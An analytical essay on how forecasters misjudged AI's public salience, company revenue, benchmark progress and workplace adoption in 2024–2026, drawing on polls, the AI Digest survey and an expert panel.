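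These places were hardly typical, because a question usually gets onto a local ballot only where somebody is already angry. But wider polls also found opposition. In September, Quinnipiac University found that 72% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their community and 21% supported one, EconoTimes reports. *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (Kiley, Shepard and colleagues, 2026) found that 61% of registered voters disliked officials who supported building data centres in their area, while 8% liked them. Among Democrats, 75% disliked such officials, and Republicans were also more likely to dislike them (44%) than to like them (14%). But far fewer people feel strongly about the subject than oppose data centres, since only 30% in Gallup's poll called it extremely important to their vote.

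Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, made data centres central to his campaign and called his opponent "the face of data centers", Trapnell reports. In Texas, the winning Democratic Senate candidate wanted to end a data centre sales tax exemption projected to cost about $3.3 billion, according to Ruddock (2026), in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. These results don't show that the issue won either race, since the president's approval rating was around 30% and the economy was the top issue almost everywhere.

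Trapnell lists the voters' complaints as the sites' demand for water and electricity, their land use, noise from cooling systems and generators, and pressure on local grids. These complaints had little to do with what chatbots say, and a chemical plant might have met similar resistance. The votes are good evidence that AI's physical infrastructure had become a political issue in some towns, but weak evidence of what voters think about AI itself.

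### Why heavy use did not make AI a leading issue

People use chatbots by choice. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 74% of chatbot users said they enjoyed using them at least to some extent, and only 5% said they did not enjoy it at all. People who dislike chatbots can usually avoid them, unlike the price of petrol. Heavy use of a product shows that people want it, which is a poor reason to expect them to demand government action.

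Job loss, the harm that worries people most, also lies mainly in the future, whereas higher prices had already affected people. Many also expect it to happen to somebody else. In Gallup's 2026 survey, 79% of Americans thought AI would reduce the number of jobs over the next ten years. But when Ipsos asked people in many countries in 2025 whether AI would replace their own job within five years, only 11% called it very likely and 56% said it wasn't likely. The two polls cover different populations and periods, but the gap is large enough to suggest that many people worry about the job market but not about their own job.

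Political priorities also tend to follow events. In June 2022, shortly after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas, 55% of voters rated gun policy extremely important. Four months later that share had fallen 17 points, according to Gallup (2022), although Congress had passed a new gun law by then, which may have eased some of the concern. Generative AI became famous through the launch of a free and entertaining website, which gave voters no reason to be angry, and by 2026 they also had a war and rising living costs to worry about.

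It may also matter that voters had no obvious way to change AI by voting. In Pew's survey, 67% had little or no confidence that the government could regulate it effectively. A data centre, by contrast, has a site, a company behind it and a local council that can refuse permission. Tamilla Triantoro of Quinnipiac University said that "AI faces a public acceptance test when it acquires a physical address". Residents can also see the drawbacks before construction starts, while the benefits go mostly to chatbot users elsewhere.

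A forecaster in 2021 who knew that half of American adults would be using chatbots by 2026 might well have expected AI to dominate that year's elections. The congressional staff surveyed in April 2026 made nearly the opposite mistake. They were right that AI wouldn't be among the top national issues, but they could list only three such issues, which left no room to predict a dispute over a building site in Ohio.

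## Forecasts made after 2022: did forecasters correct the error?

Two years after ChatGPT's launch, several hundred people who follow AI closely forecast what AI would be able to do by the end of 2025, how much revenue its makers would earn, and how many Americans would consider technology the country's most important problem. Their forecasts of AI's abilities were fairly accurate, but they predicted only about half the actual revenue and about three times the actual level of public concern.

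### A survey of enthusiasts

The website AI Digest ran the survey from 30 November 2024, two years after ChatGPT came out, to 20 January 2025. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that it had 421 respondents. AI Digest found most of them through its newsletter and X posts, and they were not typical even of people who work on AI. Epoch AI reports that 73% had some professional or academic experience in the field, but four out of five of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, whereas the researchers AI Impacts surveyed in 2023 gave that a 50% chance by 2047. Three-quarters thought there was more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

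The table shows their median forecasts for five tests of ability. OpenAI announced a much better model, o3, while the survey was open, so the starting scores include its results.

| Test | What it consists of | Best score with o3 | Median forecast for end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Open-ended machine learning problems (human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing real problems in Python software | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
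| Cybench | Tasks from professional hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Simple tasks on a computer desktop | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Extremely hard mathematics problems | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |

The forecasts look less accurate if one compares predicted and actual gains instead of final scores. The SWE-Bench score rose a little over half as much as the median forecaster expected, while the Cybench score rose 74% more than expected and the OSWorld score about a third more. But the forecasts were not consistently too low or too high, and two of the five were almost exactly right.

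The FrontierMath forecast was probably partly lucky. About a third of the ranked forecasters answered before the o3 announcement, when the best score was 2%, so an answer of 40% meant predicting a twentyfold rise. For those who answered afterwards, the same answer meant predicting less than a doubling.

The biggest miss, on Cybench, came partly from misjudging what AI companies would do, as well as what AI could do. Many respondents wrongly expected companies to avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test because that would bring unwelcome scrutiny.

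These forecasts were much better than those of the 2022 tournament, but different people made them, so the improvement doesn't show that anyone learned from the earlier mistake. The later forecasters may have done better because they were enthusiasts, who tend to expect fast progress, and progress that year was fast. Within the group, however, those who expected human-level machines by 2030 were no more accurate than those who expected them later.

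None of the survey's eleven questions was about how many people would use AI. Five were about test scores, four about the risk levels OpenAI would assign to its own models, one about revenue and one about public concern. Two years after ChatGPT's launch, the organisers still asked about public use of AI only indirectly, through the companies' revenue.

### Where the missing revenue came from

For the revenue question, forecasters predicted the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, meaning what the companies would earn in a year at their current rate. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion. The outcome was $30.4 billion, 1.9 times the forecast.

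Part of the problem was the starting value. The survey gave the current total as $4.7 billion, but this relied on an OpenAI figure from August 2024. Epoch AI later estimated that, at the end of 2024, OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $5.5 billion and Anthropic's about $0.9 billion, for a total of $6.4 billion. The miss therefore splits into two parts:

**outcome ÷ forecast = (true start ÷ stated start) × (actual growth ÷ forecast growth)**

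The true start was 6.4 ÷ 4.7, or 1.36 times the stated one. The median forecast implied growth by a factor of 16 ÷ 4.7, or 3.4, while revenue actually grew by a factor of 30.4 ÷ 6.4, or 4.75, which is 1.40 times as much. Multiplying 1.36 by 1.40 gives 1.9. By this calculation, nearly half of the miss came from a number that was out of date before anyone made a forecast. If the survey had given $6.4 billion and respondents had expected the same growth, their median would have been about $21.8 billion. (The $6.4 billion leaves out xAI. Including it would attribute slightly more of the miss to old data.)

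This assumes that respondents took $4.7 billion as the value for December. If they knew it dated from August, they were forecasting growth by a factor of 3.4 over 16 months, or 2.5 a year. This fits well with the many written explanations that mention growth of two to three times a year. At that rate, revenue would have passed $6.4 billion in December 2024, so the miss would be due entirely to an error about growth and not to the old figure. Epoch AI read 33 explanations, but most were too vague to show which calculation respondents had done.

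The organisers could have avoided the ambiguity by putting a date next to the number. A figure that is four months old is accurate enough for a slow-growing quantity such as the American population, but at the rate of growth in 2025, a revenue figure that old would have been too low by a factor of about 1.7.

Forecasters who could revise their answers came much closer. The 13 forecasters on Metaculus' *What will be the sum of OpenAI, Anthropic, and xAI's publicly reported ...* (2024) reached an estimate of $29.8 billion. But the question stayed open until the last day of 2025, so they may have relied mostly on news reports.

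Even people with strong views about AI's importance made this mistake. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who came third in the survey, wrote on Planned Obsolescence that her forecasts had been somewhat too high for test scores and much too low for revenue.

OpenAI also underestimated its own revenue. In December 2022, Reuters reported that the company had told investors to expect $200 million in 2023 and $1 billion in 2024. By the end of 2023, OpenAI was earning more than $2 billion a year, or about $167 million a month, which is most of what it had projected for the whole year. If the annual rate then rose steadily to $5.5 billion by the end of 2024, revenue for that year was between $2 billion and $5.5 billion, at least double the projection. OpenAI made the projection with at most a couple of weeks of data on ChatGPT.

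This doesn't show that the survey's respondents misjudged how many people would use AI. ChatGPT had just over 300 million weekly users in December 2024 and about 850 million a year later, judging by announcements made before and after that date, a 2.8-fold increase. If a forecaster had known this in advance and assumed that revenue would grow at the same rate, she would have predicted about $18 billion, not much better than the median forecast. The three companies' revenue grew much faster than ChatGPT's user base, so most of the error may have been about how much customers, including businesses and programmers, would pay.

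### Too much concern, too soon

The same respondents overestimated how worried the public would be about technology. They were asked what percentage of Americans would name computers or advancing technology as the country's most important problem. The figure was about 0.4% in 2024. The median forecast for the end of 2025 was 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%.

Here the starting value was up to date, so the whole error was in the forecast of growth. The median forecast implied that the share would rise by a factor of four or five, but it rose by a factor of about one and a half. Epoch AI suspects that many respondents expected concern to grow but stay small, and picked a round number like 1% or 2%. But some gave figures above 5% because they thought job losses and safety fears would make AI a major public issue within the year.

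Forecasts on two similar Metaculus questions were also too high, though by less. The latest estimate for *What percentage of Americans will identify computers/technology advancement as the US's most ...* was 1.15%. A version for a Harvard student group, which Metaculus (2025) closed in February 2025 after ten forecasts, had an estimate of 1.24%.

Three employees of the AI Futures Project did particularly well on this question, according to the project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. They did so even though they are about as worried about AI as anyone, and people who spend their days thinking about AI probably overestimate how much everybody else does. One of them, Kokotajlo, came 41st overall. Both his forecasts here and his 2021 story were better than most on public attention to AI.

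A bolder forecast comes from a question Metaculus opened in June 2025 about the share of Americans who will name AI or advancing technology as the most important problem in January 2028. The estimate was once 19.3%, according to Metaculus' *What percentage of Americans will consider AI or advancement of computers/technology ...* (2025), but the question's current page shows that it later fell to 11.7%. Even the lower figure is almost 19 times the share at the end of 2025. It would put technology above inflation (9%) and not far below immigration (14%) in the polls that forecasters cite on that page.

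Even if the share kept growing by a factor of about 1.6 a year, the fastest rate that can be derived from the 2024 and 2025 figures, it would reach only about 1.7% by January 2028. The forecasters must therefore expect an event that makes people far more concerned about AI. That could happen, since AI is already a campaign issue in places with data centres, and a wave of layoffs or a serious accident could raise concern quickly. But concern that follows an event also fades, as concern about guns did within months in 2022. Because this question depends on a single month, a forecaster could be right that AI will briefly alarm everyone in 2027 and still be wrong about January 2028.

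### Forecasts of working hours and companionship

The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the 2022 tournament, began asking about adoption directly in 2025. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 computer scientists, economists, AI company employees and policy experts who answer a new set of questions every month. The institute also asks superforecasters and members of the public the same questions. The table shows the median forecasts for two measures of use in the United States.

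| Measure | Starting value shown | Experts, 2025 | Experts, 2027 | Experts, 2030 | Experts, 2040 | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work hours assisted by generative AI | 2% | 4% | 8% | 18% | Not asked | 10% in 2030 |
| Adults using AI for companionship at least once a day | 6% | Not asked | 10% | 15% | 30% | 20% in 2040 |

The starting value for work hours, 2%, was out of date, like the one for revenue. It was the midpoint of the first range that Bick and colleagues published, 0.5% to 3.5%. The February 2025 version of their paper gave 1% to 5%, and a later version gave 1.6% to 6.6%, with a midpoint of 4.1%. The panel's background text quoted the 2% next to a range of 1.3% to 5.4%, which has a midpoint of 3.35%. The St. Louis Fed's *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025) explains that the researchers revised the survey's 2024 results because they had changed the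 order of the questions.

The median expert expected the share to double to 4%, but by the revised estimate, it was already 4% in November 2024. According to the FRED Blog, it had risen to 6.3% by the second quarter of 2026. If the share rose steadily, it was about 5.6% in November 2025.

By the formula used for revenue, the old starting value made the forecast too low by a factor of 2.05. But the experts also expected the share to double, and it grew by a factor of about 1.4, which made the forecast too high by a factor of about 1.5. These errors partly cancelled, so the forecast of 4% was below the actual 5.6% by a factor of 1.4. The experts had therefore overestimated how fast AI was spreading at work, though comparing only the two percentages would suggest the opposite. The median expert did give even odds that the share would be between 2.5% and 6%, and it was. But the institute published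 these forecasts in November 2025, so the experts were mostly estimating the present.

Their forecast for 2027 looks good, if slightly low. From November 2024 to May 2026, the share rose by 2.2 percentage points. If it rises by the same number of points every 18 months, it will be about 8.5% in November 2027 and 13% in November 2030. If it instead grows by the same percentage every 18 months, it will be nearly 10% in 2027 and 23% in 2030. The experts' 18% for 2030 is about halfway between the two 2030 figures. The public's 10% is below both, and would be right only if growth slowed.

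The experts who gave high and low forecasts disagreed mainly about what limits use. Those with high forecasts argued that Microsoft, Google and others were building AI into programs people already had, so that, in one expert's words, "you don't 'go to AI', your software already has AI." One said that no further progress in the technology was needed. Those with low forecasts pointed out that plumbers, bartenders and care workers have little reason to use a chatbot in their jobs, and that organisations are slow to change. Both groups considered how AI spreads separately from what it can do, which hardly any forecaster had done before 2022.

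One expert with a high forecast did predict use from what AI could do. The expert cited research finding that AI could speed up around half of all work tasks, compared this with the 2% of hours that AI then assisted, and concluded that explosive growth was coming. That gap is weak evidence of how fast people will close it, because estimates of which jobs AI can affect have been an unreliable guide to which workers use it.

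Another panellist doubted that hours are a sensible measure when AI can cut a five-hour job to 30 minutes, or take over entire jobs and leave no hours to assist. The 18% forecast could therefore prove too high either because AI was less useful than expected or because it was much more useful.

The companionship forecasts are further from being resolved. Their starting value was 6%, the share of adults who said in a July 2025 poll that they used AI for companionship at least once a day. The Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) reports that 27% of adults used AI for social, emotional and personal purposes in May 2026. This doesn't show that the 2030 forecast of 15% has already come true, because the 27% includes people who use AI to amuse themselves or to ask for advice about a friendship, and who may not do so every day.

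The experts disagreed about companionship partly because they assumed different ceilings for the market. One assumed it was limited to the quarter or so of adults who see a therapist, while others thought anybody lonely might want an AI companion, or might get used to one because it was built into their phone or car. As with the Bass model, a few years of data can't show which ceiling is right.

### OpenAI's billion users

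In 2022, OpenAI's employees expected ChatGPT to have at most 100,000 users in its first week. By 2025, the company was too optimistic. The Next Web reported that OpenAI hoped to have a billion weekly users by the end of 2025, but the company did not announce that number until 31 July 2026.

At the end of 2025, ChatGPT had about 850 million users, only about 15% short of OpenAI's goal. The delay was seven months because growth had slowed to about 20 million users a month. At the mid-2025 rate of 50 million a month, making up the shortfall would have taken three months.

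A company's goal isn't a forecast, either. Managers often set targets they don't expect to reach, so OpenAI may have been less surprised by missing this one than by ChatGPT's first week.

Anyone who concluded that growth was coming to an end would also have been wrong, because OpenAI announced 1.2 billion users two months later, even if part of the increase came from a change in what it counted.

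### Ability again

Forecasters did well on AI's abilities in 2025, but one result suggests that they fell behind again in 2026. Between 20 April and 11 May, the expert panel forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time the task takes a skilled person. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, the testing organisation METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The record had roughly doubled in less than three weeks, when forecasters had expected that to take eight months. Part of the gap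 was again due to a delay in measurement, since Anthropic had already announced the model in April.

By then the experts had slightly raised their broader expectations. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, their average forecast of AI's impact on society by 2040 rose by 0.2 levels on a ten-level scale, where credit cards are at level 7 and electricity is at level 8. Superforecasters, who had started lower, raised their average forecast by about 0.4 levels.

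AI Digest's second survey should show whether other forecasters adjusted too. It closed in January 2026 and asked about test scores, revenue and public opinion over the year, so nobody can score all the forecasts until the year ends.

### Does the bias have one direction?

The forecasts of use, revenue and attention made since ChatGPT's launch don't all err in the same direction.

| Forecaster | Quantity | Forecast | Outcome | Outcome ÷ forecast |
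|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022 | Its revenue in 2024 | $1 billion | Between $2 billion and $5.5 billion | 2 to 5.5 |
| AI Digest respondents | Revenue of three AI companies, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 1.9 |
| Expert panel | Work hours assisted by generative AI, 2025 | 4% | About 5.6% | 1.4 |
| OpenAI | Weekly users, end of 2025 (a goal) | 1 billion | About 850 million | 0.85 |
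| AI Digest respondents | Americans naming technology as the top problem, end of 2025 | 2% | About 0.6% | 0.3 |

Of the forecasts for 2025, the one for public concern was furthest off relative to the predicted value, and it was too high. The forecast of work hours overestimated growth but was still too low because it started from too low a value.

These errors may follow a pattern. Forecasters underestimated revenue, which a fairly small number of heavy users can raise quickly, and results on several tests of ability, where one new model can set a record overnight. They overestimated how fast workers would change their habits and voters their priorities, which both depend on millions of people. But the pattern was found afterwards in a handful of numbers, and it doesn't fit ChatGPT's first two months, when tens of millions of people started using it.

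If a forecaster had concluded from 2022 that people always underestimate AI and doubled every forecast for 2025, the revenue forecast would have been $32 billion, very close to the outcome. But the forecast for work hours would have been 8%, about as far above the outcome as the original was below it. The forecast for the share of Americans calling technology the country's most important problem would have been 4%, more than six times the actual share.
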